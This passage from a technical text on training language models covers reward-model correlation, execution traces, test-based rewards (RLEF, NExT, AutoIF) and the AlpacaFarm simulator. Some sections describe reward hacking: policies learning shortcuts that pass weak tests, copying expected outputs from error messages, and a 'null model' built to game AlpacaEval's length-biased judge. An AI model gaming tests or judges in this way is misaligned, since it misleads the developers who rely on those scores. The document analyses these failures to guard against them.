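The average product is 100, and each set of advantages has a standard deviation of about 12.2, so the correlation is $100/150$, or 0.67. The developer then averages these correlations over prompts.

Comparing raw scores across all prompts could be misleading. If both graders give high scores to answers about easy topics and low scores to answers about hard ones, their raw scores correlate well even when the reward model orders the answers within each topic at random. A policy trained with GRPO would learn nothing useful from that reward model, because GRPO compares only answers to the same prompt.

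The measure has a simple justification. If one small training step changes each answer's probability in proportion to the reward model's advantage, the expert's average score changes by

$$\Delta J \approx \eta\,\mathbb{E}\big[R_{\text{expert}}\,A_{\text{reward}}\big]$$

where $\eta$ is the step size and $R_{\text{expert}}$ is the expert's score. In the example, the expectation is 100, the same as the average product, so the expert's score should rise.

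In practice, this prediction is too optimistic, usually showing an improvement even when the expert's scores were falling. Ye and Benton suggest that quality can collapse suddenly when answers become incoherent or far too long, which a calculation based on small steps misses.

The measure is more useful for comparing similar reward models, such as two rubrics. It is less reliable across different types, since few-shot prompts with high correlations still failed quickly. In one experiment by Raychev and colleagues, partly trained reward models produced better policies than more accurate, fully trained ones, which is another reason for caution. However, they measured accuracy on a fixed set of human-written stories, whereas advantage correlation can use the policy's current answers.

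During training, the correlation falls as the policy moves away from the answers the reward model was trained on. It falls faster for reward models that are easier to over-optimize, so a sharp drop is a good reason to pause and collect new critiques. A positive correlation doesn't guarantee that training is still helping, so the developer should also check whether the expert's average score is rising.

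A clean measurement takes about 1,000 graded answers, for example 16 answers to each of 60 prompts. These answers need scores but not critiques, which saves writing time. However, an expert who gives only written comments for training will still have to score some answers for this measurement.

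## Learning from program execution

An expert needs several minutes to write a critique, while a computer can run a test in a fraction of a second. Developers can use the results to reward the model for passing tests, to train it to repair its code using error messages, or to train it to predict what a program does line by line. The evidence is strongest for rewarding passed tests. Training on repairs helps mainly when the model will also see test results when it is used, and training on execution traces has so far improved output prediction much more than code writing.

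### Recording a trace

Python can report on a program while it runs. The built-in function `sys.settrace` registers a second function, the tracer, and the interpreter then calls the tracer at every new line and every return:

```
import sys

def tracer(frame, event, arg):
    if event == "line":
        print(frame.f_lineno, frame.f_locals)
    elif event == "return":
        print("return", arg)
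    return tracer

sys.settrace(tracer)
largest([-5, -2, -9])
sys.settrace(None)
```

For answer B, the version of `largest` that starts from 0, this prints nine lines and then the return value. If the function is at the top of its own file, the output begins:

```
2 {'nums': [-5, -2, -9]}
3 {'nums': [-5, -2, -9], 'best': 0}
4 {'nums': [-5, -2, -9], 'best': 0, 'n': -5}
3 {'nums': [-5, -2, -9], 'best': 0, 'n': -5}
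```

The interpreter calls the tracer just before it runs a line, so the effect of line 2 appears in the entry for line 3. Unless the recorder shifts the states by one entry, it will attribute the change in `best` to the wrong line. The fourth entry is for line 3 again, not line 5, which shows that the comparison on line 4 was false.

In *What I Cannot Execute, I Do Not Understand*, Armengol-Estapé, Carbonneaux and colleagues (2025) built a larger tracer on the same function. It follows calls into helper functions in the same file but not into imported libraries. It also ignores events from compiled C code, because the model has no access to the source that produced them.

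Other languages need other tools, such as the debugger gdb for C++, which can record the lines and variables. In *CodeAlchemy*, Gupta, Prasad and Panda (2026) built CodeTrace without debuggers. It contains 1.3 million pairs of programs and traces in 14 languages. They had a language model rewrite each source file to print 15 to 25 labeled events when run. For answer B, one event might be `TRACE:BRANCH:largest:n=-5,taken=False`. The method works in any language that can print, but the trace describes the rewritten program, which may not behave exactly like the original.

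### Turning the trace into text

The raw output repeats the whole list at every step. Ni, Allamanis and colleagues (2024), in *NExT*, instead write the trace into the program as comments, and record only the variables that change. In their format, the failing run of answer B becomes:

```
1  def largest(nums):       # (0) nums=[-5, -2, -9];
2      best = 0             # (1) best=0;
3      for n in nums:       # (2) n=-5; (3) n=-2; (4) n=-9;
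4          if n > best:
5              best = n
6      return best          # (5) __return__=0
```

The numbers in parentheses show the order of the changes. For long loops, the format leaves out the middle iterations. About 95% of the examples in Ni and colleagues' main benchmark fit into 2,000 tokens in this format, compared with 60% in an older format that lists every executed line with its variables. The newer format adds no comment to a line that runs without changing a variable, such as line 4, or to a line that never runs, such as line 5, so a reader has to work out from the code whether an uncommented line ran.

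A third option is ordinary prose. *Self-Execution Simulation Improves Coding Models* (Maimon, Yoran and colleagues, 2026) used Qwen3-32B to translate recorded traces into explanations. For answer B, the model might write: "`best` starts at 0. None of the three numbers is greater than 0, so `best` never changes and the function returns 0." Prose can summarize a loop and give the reason for a result. The researchers discarded explanations that ended with the wrong output, but this check doesn't catch wrong steps that still lead to the right output.

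### Inputs, sandboxes and limits

Most code comes without inputs to run it on. Armengol-Estapé and colleagues had Llama 3 8B write test calls for about 300,000 Python functions and added more by fuzzing (generating inputs automatically). They dropped calls that caused errors, near-duplicates, and calls that ran too little of the code, which left about six inputs per function. Dropping the errors keeps the data clean but leaves few examples of crashes, which a model used for debugging most needs to learn from.

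Line coverage, the share of lines an input causes to run, is also a poor guide to whether the input can expose a bug. Answer B runs every line on the list `[3, 8, 5]` and returns the right result, while the list `[-5, -2, -9]` exposes the bug even though line 5 never runs.

Programs from unknown sources or from a model should run in a sandbox, an isolated environment where they can't damage files or reach other systems. Each run also needs limits on time and memory, since a faulty loop may never end. Gupta and colleagues' sandboxes installed each program's libraries at run time, which requires network access. Installing the libraries first and then cutting the connection would be safer.

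A trace is a useful training target only if the code and the input determine it. A program that prints the current time gives a different trace on every run, and no model could predict it. Gupta and colleagues ran each file three times and removed files whose traces were empty or inconsistent. This left 1.3 million of the 4 million files, a reduction of about two thirds (the paper says about 75%).

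Three runs won't catch every program with unpredictable output. If a program chooses between two paths at random, all three runs will agree a quarter of the time. A program that draws random numbers from a fixed seed passes every time, although nobody could predict the numbers by reading the code. Gupta and colleagues removed such programs from their test set but mention no similar filter for the training data.

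Maimon and colleagues excluded traces with more than 10,000 events or more than 1 megabyte of data, following the rule used for Code World Model, an earlier model from Meta. Answer B would reach the event limit on a list of about 5,000 negative numbers. If the recorder copied the whole list at each step, as the tracer above does, the trace would reach the size limit on a list of roughly 350 short numbers.

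Tracing limits also change which programs remain in the data. In a study of C++ programs, a 500-second time limit and other tracing failures left only 9,145 of 21,713 slow programs with a usable trace.

### Tests as a reward

When tests set the reward, an answer usually has to pass all of them. If the reward were instead the share of tests passed, and nine of ten tests used positive numbers, answer B would earn 0.9 despite its bug. Partial credit is useful when no answer passes every test, but it makes an almost correct program hard to distinguish from a correct one.

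Training with rewards from tests usually improves first attempts on new problems, though often by only a few points, as in the GRPO runs by Adhinarta and colleagues. Maimon and colleagues report a larger gain with the 32-billion-parameter Code World Model. After training on about 12,200 competition problems, it solved 60.8% of 282 new ones on the first attempt, while Meta's released version solved 49.0%. On another 287 problems, the figures were 61.0% and 57.4%. The two versions also differed in their earlier fine-tuning, so the test reward may not explain the whole gain.

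The reward does not help every model. *RLEF* (Gehring, Zheng et al., 2024) trained two Llama 3.1 models on single attempts at competition problems. On the test set, the 70-billion-parameter model improved from 25.9% to 27.3%, while the 8-billion-parameter model fell from 11.6% to 9.9%.

### Training a model to repair its code

A failing test produces a message as well as a verdict, but before 2024 models made little use of such messages. For the same number of answers, it was often better to ignore the errors and write new programs from scratch. Gehring and colleagues trained Llama to use the errors with a method they call RLEF (reinforcement learning from execution feedback), which works as follows:

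1. The model reads a problem and writes a program.
2. A sandbox runs the program on the public tests, the few examples that come with the problem.
3. If any test fails, the results and error messages go into the conversation, and the model writes another program. It has three attempts in total.
4. When the public tests pass or the attempts run out, the last program runs on all the tests, including private ones the model never sees. The reward is 1 if every test passes and −1 otherwise.

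An attempt without valid code lowers the reward by a further 0.2, and PPO updates the model. The private tests are meant to prevent copying. A message such as "expected -2, got 0" shows the right output for one input, so without private tests the model could earn the reward by writing that output into its next program.

Private tests also make the reward stricter than the messages. If the only public test for `largest` is `[3, 8, 5]`, answer B passes it and the conversation ends. A private test with negative numbers then produces a reward of −1, but the model never gets a message about the bug.

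These are the results on 165 problems from CodeContests, a collection of programming competition tasks. In both columns the model writes up to three programs and submits one:

| Model | Three independent attempts | Attempts with feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.8% | 10.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B after RLEF | 9.7% | 16.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 26.2% | 27.4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B after RLEF | 30.3% | 40.1% |
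| GPT-4o | 25.3% | 24.3% |

Before RLEF, feedback made almost no difference, and the Llama models often returned the same program after an error. After RLEF, feedback raised the smaller model's score by 6 points and the larger model's by 10. Fine-tuning on successful conversations did not improve the test score, so reinforcement learning seems to have been necessary here.

The model did use the content of the messages, since it repaired fewer programs when Gehring and colleagues replaced them with errors from an unrelated program. But its chance of solving a problem at least once in ten conversations fell only slightly, because part of what it had learned was to try something different after a failure. Training also helped less when the model could write 100 programs and submit 10, raising its score from 50.3% to 54.5%, which suggests that it could already produce many of the solutions before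 training.

RLEF's effect on answers written without feedback is less clear, and the combined results show no real difference between RLEF and training on single attempts. Without feedback, the larger model scored 30.3% after RLEF and 27.3% after single-attempt training on the test problems, but 25.8% and 28.3% on the 117 validation problems.

RLEF's results are now mainly of historical interest, though its design is still in use. On the combined 282 validation and test problems, Llama 70B trained with RLEF solved about 39% in three attempts. Code World Model, which is less than half the size, solves 60.8% in one attempt.

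Maimon and colleagues also trained Code World Model in the style of RLEF. Given real test results and up to ten attempts, it solved 65.3% of the problems. But its first attempt was right only 57.8% of the time, 3 points lower than the version trained on single attempts. The difference could be due to chance, since there was only one model of each kind, or to this model also having to learn to predict program output. Still, there is no sign that learning to repair code improved the first attempt. Training for repair therefore makes sense for a developer whose product can run tests, but there is little reason to do it if users copy the first answer.

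Later methods such as SDPO try to improve the model's first attempt by using the error message directly. Results have been mixed, and Barnes reports a null result on KernelBench.

### NExT: traces in the prompt

NExT puts the trace in the prompt and trains the model to explain the bug, then fix it. For answer B, the model would read the commented program above and might write that `best` stays at 0 because every number is negative.

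Chen and colleagues paid people to write explanations of this kind, but NExT has the model write its own. For each hard problem, the model samples 32 explanations with repairs. The method keeps those whose repaired program passes the tests, fine-tunes the original model on them, and repeats this for ten rounds, sampling from the improved model each time. A wrong explanation can pass this filter if its repair works, although human raters found the explanations better after training.

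Google's PaLM 2-L repaired 23.2% of faulty MBPP programs before training and 49.3% after it. Most of that gain did not come from the traces:

| Training | Traces in use | Programs repaired |
|---|---|---|
| None | Yes | 23.2% |
| None | No | 19.0% |
| NExT with traces | Yes | 49.3% |
| NExT with traces | No | 40.8% |
| NExT without traces | No | 44.1% |

The same procedure without any traces reached 44.1%, so traces added about 5 points. Without traces at inference, the model trained with them did worse than the one trained without them, apparently because it had not learned to work without them.

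On a second set of 164 faulty programs, traces added 4 points when the model wrote explanations and 13 when it wrote only the repair, so traces and written explanations may partly replace each other. Ni and colleagues measured only repairs, so NExT provides no evidence on writing new programs.

### Traces as targets

A model can also learn to produce the trace itself. It reads the code and the input and predicts each state in turn, and the hope is that a model that can follow a program will write better ones. If $s_t$ is the state after step $t$, the usual loss is

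$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_t \log \pi(s_t \mid \text{code}, s_0, \dots, s_{t-1})$$

The history grows with every step, which makes long runs a problem. Armengol-Estapé and colleagues tested an alternative in which the model sees only the code and the latest state:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_t \log \pi(s_t \mid \text{code}, s_{t-1})$$

The latest state then has to contain everything that matters. In a loop over `[3, 3, 5]`, the value `n = 3` doesn't show whether the loop is on its first or second element, so the tracer must also record the position.

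They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on each format and asked it to predict what functions return. CruxEval consists of short Python functions, the MBPP functions have nested loops, and the Collatz program counts the steps of a number sequence that can run for hundreds of lines.

| What the model predicts | CruxEval | MBPP, nested loops | Collatz |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the return value | 49.3% | 47.3% | 4 of 9 |
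| All variables after each line | 78.7% | 64.5% | 4 of 9 |
| Changed variables after each line | 79.7% | 77.4% | 5 of 9 |
| Next state from the latest state, by line | 73.3% | 73.1% | 8 of 9 |
| Next state from the latest state, by machine-level instruction | 73.5% | 78.5% | Not given |

Recording only the changes in program state is the best default, because the traces are short and work well for ordinary functions. Keeping only the latest state is worth the extra effort for long runs. In one case, the model predicted 14,055 consecutive states without a mistake.

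Small error rates matter because the mistakes add up. The line-by-line model in the fourth row got 96.3% of individual states fully correct on CruxEval and needed 8.3 steps on average. If errors were independent, it would finish correctly about 73% of the time ($0.963^{8.3}$), which is almost exactly its measured score.

### Does predicting traces improve writing code?

The gains on writing code are small or hard to interpret:

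| Trace data added to training | Model | Predicting output (CruxEval) | Writing code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed variables, 10% of fine-tuning data | Llama 3.1 8B | 36.4% to 38.8% | HumanEval 56.7% to 58.5%, MBPP 52.2% to 53.0% |
| Natural-language traces | Qwen2.5-7B | 48.5% to 75.5% | No decline reported |
| CodeTrace, as part of a larger mixture | 3-billion-parameter model | 38.5% to 40.8% | HumanEval 42.7% to 40.2%, MBPP 31.0% to 38.6% |

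HumanEval has 164 short Python tasks, so the gain in the first row is three tasks. Armengol-Estapé and colleagues also tried other trace formats, one of which lowered the HumanEval score by 3 points. They found no conclusive improvement in writing code.

Training on CodeTrace teaches a model to predict traces very well, but it may or may not help the model write code. The researchers trained one model on a mixture that included CodeTrace and another on the same mixture without it. Adding the traces raised the score from 21.6% to 32.6% on Java tasks and from 17.8% to 53.6% on Go tasks. However, the same base model trained only on ordinary Go and other code scored 74.7% on Go. The mixture without traces had therefore probably damaged some basic habit, such as using the expected layout for an answer, and the traces partly restored it. Problems of this kind change scores a great deal in this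 study, and there was only a single run of each model.

Code World Model is the largest attempt to build on this idea. *CWM* (2025), by Meta's FAIR CodeGen Team, reports that before its final fine-tuning the model learned from records of Python interpreter states and of an agent working on software inside a container. The paper presents its results on step-by-step simulation as early ones. Maimon and colleagues' tests allow a rough comparison with Qwen3-32B, which is the same size. The released Code World Model scored 49.0% against Qwen3-32B's 44.7% on one set of competition problems, and 57.4% against 58.6% on the other. These scores show no obvious advantage for Code World Model, and the two models differ in too many ways for the comparison to settle the value of traces.

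Maimon and colleagues used prediction more directly. Their models write several programs, predict what each would print on the public tests, and submit the one with the most correct predictions. This raised the share of correct submissions by 2 to 8 points, though the paper's introduction gives a maximum of 5.5. Predictions can also replace test results in a repair loop, where the trained Code World Model solved 63.2% of problems, only 2 points below its result with real execution. Repair changed 10.4% of all its solutions from wrong to right and 5.0% from right to wrong, so it fixed about a quarter of the programs that were wrong at first.

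Models need training for this skill. When models without that training used the same loop, Qwen3-32B lost 10.6 points on one set of problems and 20.1 on the other. The released Code World Model lost 4.8 and 7.4 points, even though it had been trained extensively on traces.

Prediction is unnecessary for competition problems, since running the tests is fast and always right. It makes more sense when a run takes hours, needs software that isn't available, or involves an incomplete program. Maimon and colleagues tested only single-file competition programs, so its value in those settings is still unknown.

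### Where traces made things worse

Traces seem well suited to making code faster, because they show which lines run most often. Di Menna, Traini and colleagues (2025) tested this on C++ programs in *Investigating Execution-Aware Language Models for Code Optimization*. They trained twelve versions of CodeT5+, a small model with 220 million parameters, on four kinds of information: which lines ran, how often each ran, which branches ran, and the final values of variables. Some versions learned to predict this information before training on optimization, and others received it in the prompt.

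None of the twelve was significantly better than the plain model, and nine were significantly worse. The plain model produced programs that were correct 18.75% of the time and 1.79 times as fast on average. When the model first learned to predict how often lines ran, those figures fell to about 12% and 1.5. Putting the counts in the prompt gave a speedup of 2.11, compared with 2.09 for a plain model trained on the same programs.

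The design may have discarded the useful information. To simplify the counts, the researchers sorted them into a few groups, the highest of which was "21 or more". A line that runs 30 times therefore has the same label as one that runs 30 million times, although only the second is worth optimizing. The model was also tiny by current standards and usually failed to produce a working program. The study is good evidence against this training method but only weak evidence against traces in general. A developer who wants fast code can avoid the problem with grouped counts by using measured running time as the reward.

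Adding runtime information to a prompt without any training doesn't help much. *Themisto* (Grotov and Titov, 2025) gave five models from 2024 the values of all variables in a data-science notebook and asked them to predict the next output. Four models' scores barely changed, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's exact matches fell from 18% to 9%. The test has only 200 examples from four notebooks, and the prompts may have contained too much information.

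### Checking instructions that are not about code

Execution can also check some answers that contain no code. Suppose a user asks: "Explain inflation in at most 50 words, and don't use the word 'very'." A short program can test both conditions:

```
def follows(answer):
    short = len(answer.split()) <= 50
    return short and "very" not in answer.lower()
```

*Self-play with Execution Feedback* (2024) describes a method called AutoIF in which language models write such checks themselves. For an instruction $I$, a model writes a function $f_I$ that should return true when an answer $y$ follows the instruction. The developer samples several answers to each request and runs the function on them. The developer can then use the answers that pass as fine-tuning examples, and can pair a passing answer with a failing one for DPO.

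The function above has a bug. The word "every" contains "very", so the function rejects "Prices rise every year", which breaks no rule. AutoIF therefore checks the functions too. In one method, back-translation, a model reads the function and writes the instruction it appears to test. If this differs from the original instruction, something is wrong. Here a model would probably write "at most 50 words, without the word 'very'", which matches the original, so back-translation would miss the bug. A better way to find it is to run the function on a few sample answers, including one that contains "every".

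The function also accepts an empty answer or 50 words about gardening. A program can count words, look for required phrases, or confirm that an answer is valid JSON, but it cannot check whether an explanation of inflation is true, clear or suitable for a child. If a developer translates "explain it simply" into "use words of at most eight letters", training will optimize word length. Developers should therefore use these checks for the parts of a request that a program can verify, and combine them with preferences or ratings for the rest.

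### When the tests are wrong

Using tests as a reward assumes that programs that pass are correct, which is often false. In the repair experiments with Code World Model's own predictions, 82.5% of the submitted programs passed the public tests but only 63.2% passed the private ones. At least 23% of the programs that passed the public tests were therefore wrong. If the public tests had set the reward, training would have reinforced their faults.

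Larger test sets catch more faulty programs. HumanEval+ uses the same tasks as HumanEval but has many more tests for each. The best model in Gupta and colleagues' study scored 83.5% on the original tests and 78.7% on the larger set, so about 6% of its programs that passed the original tests were faulty.

Weak tests do more harm as training continues, because the policy moves towards whatever passes. Private tests prevent copying, but the policy can still learn a shortcut that passes all of them. If no test for `largest` has a list of only negative numbers, answer B gets the full reward, so training doesn't steer the policy away from writing `best = 0`.

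Tests can also reject correct code. The user who wanted `largest` promised a non-empty list, so answer A doesn't need to handle an empty one, but a test that expects `largest([])` to return `None` would still fail it. The policy then learns to guess at unstated requirements or, if every attempt fails, learns nothing from that problem.

A model can also fail tests because of how it names functions. Gupta and colleagues trained a model on code that another model had tidied up, and it scored 5.6% on MBPP, compared with 58.7% for a model trained on untidied code. Some MBPP tests call functions with unusual names, such as `is_Power_Of_Two`. The first model had learned the standard Python style and wrote `is_power_of_two`, so the tests could not find its function. The researchers attributed the drop to naming rather than weaker programming.

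Even carefully chosen benchmarks can have faulty tests. SWE-bench Verified tests models on real issues in software projects, and people reviewed its tasks before release. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of the 138 problems that models often failed, 27.6% of the set. At least 59.4% of those problems had flawed tests that reject correct solutions, The Decoder reported in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. That rate doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because the audit covered the problems most likely to have faults. But even if every other problem is sound, about one in six problems in the benchmark has a faulty test.

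Problems that a strong model almost never solves are either very hard or broken, and a developer can often tell which by reading a few of the rejected programs. It also helps to run the tests on several correct programs written in different ways, which should all pass, and on programs with a deliberate bug, which should fail. For example, if a developer changes `nums[0]` to `0` in answer A and the tests still pass, the tests need a list of negative numbers before anyone trains on them.

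## How AlpacaFarm simulates pairwise feedback

Rerunning tests costs almost nothing, but a researcher who wants to know whether PPO beats a simpler method on essays or advice has to pay people to compare answers. AlpacaFarm, which Dubois and colleagues released in 2023, replaces those people with prompted language models. It is meant to rank training methods cheaply, not to train the best possible model. A researcher can try many methods in simulation, then pay for human labels only for the most promising ones.

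Crowdworkers' labels for 10,000 training pairs cost $3,000, and human evaluation cost another $242 per trained model. At the simulator's prices, the same labels would cost $60 and each evaluation about $10.

The experiments all start from LLaMA 7B, a model from early 2023, fine-tuned on 10,000 examples. The scores are now outdated, but the design and validation are still useful to anyone building a simulator.

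### Thirteen annotators and a coin

Each simulated annotator is a prompt for one of three OpenAI models. Five use GPT-4, four use ChatGPT, and four use text-davinci-003, an older instruction-following model. The prompts differ in their format, their worked examples, and how many pairs the model judges at once. One of the GPT-4 prompts tells the model to favor long answers, and another tells it to favor short ones. The models sample their verdicts at random, so an annotator can give different verdicts on the same pair. AlpacaFarm shuffles the order of the two answers because the annotators tend to favor whichever comes first.

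For training, the simulator also replaces a random half of the labels with coin tosses. Half of the tosses match the original label, so 25% of all labels are flipped. Since the coin tosses are free, training labels cost half as much as evaluation labels.

Before flipping, the pool agrees with the majority of three people on 65% of pairs, and a fourth person agrees with that majority on 66%. If the flips are independent of whether a label is right, they make a quarter of the right labels wrong and a quarter of the wrong labels right:

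$$0.65 \times 0.75 + 0.35 \times 0.25 = 0.575$$

Agreement falls from 65% to 57.5%, which cuts the pool's margin over chance from 15 points to 7.5. Detecting the same preference with the same certainty therefore takes about four times as many labels.

Flipping doesn't change which answer the pool prefers on average. If the pool chose answer A, the correct version of `largest`, over the buggy answer B 90% of the time before flipping, it would still choose A 70% of the time afterward. But the gap between the two answers' Bradley-Terry rewards would shrink from $\ln(0.9/0.1) \approx 2.2$ to $\ln(0.7/0.3) \approx 0.85$. Even a unanimous preference becomes 75%, which limits the gap to $\ln(0.75/0.25) \approx 1.1$.

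This may partly explain why training settings did not carry over from simulated to human feedback. Dubois and colleagues used a KL penalty weight of 0.002 for simulated preferences and 0.02 for human ones, and attribute the difference to the scale of the reward model's scores. A researcher who picks a method in simulation therefore still has to tune it on human preferences.

### The evaluation

AlpacaFarm tests each model on 805 instructions from five public datasets. The researchers chose the mix to resemble the instructions people had typed into an online demo of Alpaca, but they could not publish the demo instructions themselves for privacy reasons. On 200 of the demo instructions, win rates correlated closely with those on the public set ($r^2 = 0.97$).

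The win rate is the share of the 805 instructions on which the judges prefer the model's answer to one by text-davinci-003, so a model that wins on 377 scores 46.8%. The 13 annotators also act as judges, but without the flips, which would pull every win rate towards 50% without changing the order of the models. Each win rate has a standard error of about 1.7 points, so small differences between methods could be due to chance.

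### Checking the simulator against people

To validate the simulator, the researchers trained and judged each method once in simulation and once with people:

| Method | Simulated win rate | Human win rate |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 46.8% | 55.1% |
| Best of 1,024 answers | 45.0% | 50.7% |
| Expert iteration | 41.9% | 45.7% |
| Fine-tuning on 52,000 examples | 39.2% | 40.7% |
| Fine-tuning on 10,000 examples | 36.7% | 44.3% |
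| Binary FeedME | 36.6% | 37.9% |

In the second row, a reward model picks the best of 1,024 answers. Expert iteration fine-tunes the model on answers picked in this way.

Dubois and colleagues report a rank correlation of 0.98 between simulation and people. That figure includes systems they had not trained, such as GPT-4 and the untuned LLaMA, which were easy to rank because they were far better or far worse than the rest. Without those systems the correlation is 0.94. Among the six methods in the table, only the two fine-tuned models swap places, so each differs in rank by $d = 1$:

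$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6 \sum d^2}{n(n^2 - 1)} = 1 - \frac{6 \times 2}{6 \times 35} \approx 0.94$$

This is a good result, but it rests on less evidence than readers might infer from the figure. The two fine-tuned models were not trained on preferences, so they test only the simulated judges. The other four methods also test the simulated training labels. Those four ranked in the same order with simulated and human feedback, which would happen by chance 1 time in 24.

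Ranking the four by answer length would give the same order. With human labels, answers averaged 683 characters for PPO after 40 steps, 680 for the best of 128, 458 for expert iteration and 371 for Binary FeedME. People preferred the longer answer 62% of the time, and the simulated annotators did so 64% of the time. The test therefore can't distinguish a simulator that matches people's standards from one that mainly matches their preference for length. Length doesn't fully explain people's preferences, though. The model fine-tuned on 10,000 examples gave the shortest answers, averaging 278 characters, and people still preferred it to Binary FeedME.

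The simulator predicts the order of methods better than the size of their gains. PPO improved on the starting model by about 10 points in simulation and 11 with people, but expert iteration gained 5 points in simulation and only 1 with people.

The selection of human annotators also slightly favored the simulator. The researchers dropped one crowdworker who agreed with GPT-4 only about half the time. That person may well have been careless, but removing people who disagree with GPT-4 raises its measured agreement with those who remain.

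### Why a single GPT-4 judge was not enough

A single GPT-4 prompt agreed with the human majority on 65% of pairs, as often as the whole pool, and another reached 68%. The simpler design also looks better by other measures, since it is more consistent. The researchers rejected it because its consistency was unrealistic. They measured how often one label from a source differed from the majority of three others from the same source:

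| Source of labels | Disagreement |
|---|---|
| Single GPT-4 prompt | 0.10 |
| 13 annotators, no flips | 0.26 |
| People | 0.35 |
| 13 annotators, 25% flips | 0.43 |

These differences matter for over-optimization. With human labels, and with labels from the pool with some of them flipped, win rates rose and then fell as PPO ran longer or the reward model chose among more answers. With the single GPT-4 judge, they did not fall. Choosing the best of 1,024 answers also looked much better than PPO with that judge, although people found PPO better. A researcher relying on the single judge would have chosen the wrong method and trained it for too long.

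This is probably because a reward model can reproduce consistent labels accurately. Noisy labels leave more errors in its scores, and the highest-scoring of 1,024 answers is often one it has overrated.

The flips contributed more than the variety of annotators. GPT-4's labels with flips led to over-optimization, while the 13 annotators without flips did not. A short calculation shows why flips alone can be enough. If a judge is perfectly consistent and 25% of its labels are flipped, the majority of three labels is right 84.4% of the time, so a fourth label differs from it with probability

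$$0.75 \times 0.156 + 0.25 \times 0.844 \approx 0.33$$

which is close to the figure for people.

Dubois and colleagues tried flip rates of 0%, 17.5%, 25% and 35%, and chose 25% because it was the lowest that produced over-optimization. The rate is therefore not an independent estimate of human noise. The simulator reproduces over-optimization partly because they tuned it to do so, which makes its ranking of methods better evidence that it works.

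Agreement on individual pairs is a weak test of a simulated judge. AlpacaEval is a benchmark that grew out of AlpacaFarm. According to its README, as reproduced on ecosyste.ms' *alpaca_eval* page, always choosing the longer answer matches the human majority on 62.2% of pairs, compared with 65.7% for a person. But when that rule ranks nine models, its ranking has a correlation of only 0.27 with people's ranking.

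### A more faithful simulator trained worse models

The researchers also asked people to judge models trained on simulated labels:

| Training | Human win rate |
|---|---|
| PPO on human preferences | 55% |
| PPO on preferences from a single GPT-4 prompt | 50% |
| Fine-tuning only | 44% |
| PPO on preferences from the 13 annotators, with flips | 43% |

AlpacaFarm's PPO gained 10 points according to the simulated judges, but people saw no improvement. Training on the GPT-4 judge's feedback produced a clearly better model, even though that judge gave misleading results about methods. The 7-point gap between the two models has a standard error of about 2.5 points, so it is unlikely to be chance.

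A simulator meant to predict what will happen with human feedback has to include the noise that makes that feedback hard to learn from, but a developer who wants to deploy the trained model has no reason to add that noise. The sensible approach is to use the noisy simulator to choose a method, and then train on labels from humans or, if those are too expensive, from a single consistent judge.

Noise is only part of the explanation, because human labels were noisy too and produced the best model. The labels may also differ in what they reward. By the calculation above, the flipped labels match the human majority only 57.5% of the time, compared with 66% for a person. But GPT-4's labels match the majority nearly as often as a person's do, and the model trained on them still finished 5 points behind.

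### What happened to AlpacaFarm and AlpacaEval

AlpacaFarm's evaluation stayed in use longer than its training simulator. It became AlpacaEval, a public leaderboard that kept the 805 instructions but replaced the pool of simulated annotators with a single GPT-4 judge. That was a reasonable change because a leaderboard benefits from consistent scores.

Developers soon learned to exploit the judge's preference for long answers. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, showed how easy this was by changing only the prompt of a GPT-4 Turbo model. Its win rate was 22.9% when they asked for concise answers and 64.3% when they asked for as much detail as possible. They corrected for this with a regression that splits each verdict into three parts:

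$$P(\text{win}) = \sigma(\text{model} + \text{length difference} + \text{instruction})$$

Setting the length term to zero estimates how often the model would win if its answers were as long as the reference model's. This narrowed the range to 41.9–51.6%. It also raised the benchmark's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98. (These happen to be the same two numbers as in AlpacaFarm's validation, but they measure something else.)

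AlpacaEval is now out of date. According to Klu's vendor guide *What is AlpacaEval?*, the leaderboard was last updated in December 2024, and its top entry is a "null model" built to game the metric. In their documentation on PyPI's *alpaca eval* page, the developers advise against using the benchmark to decide whether a model is ready to deploy.

Researchers can no longer run the original simulator through OpenAI's standard service because OpenAI has shut down the models it used. OpenAI's *Deprecations* page lists shutdown dates of January 2024 for text-davinci-003, September 2024 for the version of ChatGPT named in the AlpacaFarm paper, and March 2026 for the version of GPT-4. The AlpacaEval package includes settings for the annotator pool and stored answers from text-davinci-003, so a researcher could rebuild the simulator with newer judges. They would have to validate it against people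 again, because the 0.98 applies only to the old judges.

In the 2023 experiments, GPT-4 was much stronger than the 7-billion-parameter model being trained. A newer judge would lack this advantage when a laboratory trains its best model, because the laboratory has no stronger model to use as a judge.

### Ratings and conditioning only in binary form

AlpacaFarm included two methods that resemble training on ratings or written feedback, but simplified both to work with pairs. Binary FeedME trains on the preferred answer in each pair instead of only on top-rated answers. Binary reward conditioning works like SteerLM, but uses one token for preferred answers and another for rejected ones.

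Neither binary FeedME nor binary reward conditioning beat the fine-tuned model it started from, which scored 36.7% in simulation. Binary FeedME scored 36.6% in simulation, but 6.4 points below the starting model when people judged the outputs. Binary reward conditioning scored 32.4% in simulation, and the researchers did not test it with human judges because it had done poorly in development.

These results say little about the full methods, because a preferred answer may be only slightly better than a bad one. Suppose the quality of the model's answers follows a normal distribution. The better of two answers is on average 0.56 standard deviations above the mean, and flipping 25% of the labels cuts that to 0.28. A rating filter that keeps only the top tenth of answers would select ones averaging 1.75 standard deviations above the mean. Binary FeedME in simulation was therefore training on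 answers barely better than the model's usual ones, so it is not surprising that its score didn't change. (This doesn't explain the drop with people.)

Expert iteration, which filters more strictly by keeping the answer a reward model scores highest, did somewhat better and gained 5 points in simulation. Quark also trains on high-scoring answers, but it finished slightly below the starting model.

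Binary reward conditioning has a similar weakness, since its single token carries much less information than several scores or a written comment. AlpacaFarm did not test methods that condition on multiple scores or written comments.

### Why AlpacaFarm used only pairs

Dubois and colleagues studied only pairwise feedback so that every method would have the same annotation cost. This was reasonable for a first benchmark because the price of feedback varies so much by type. The $3,000 they spent on 10,000 comparisons would have paid for only about 130 of the critiques with repairs that Chen and colleagues collected for ILF on code.

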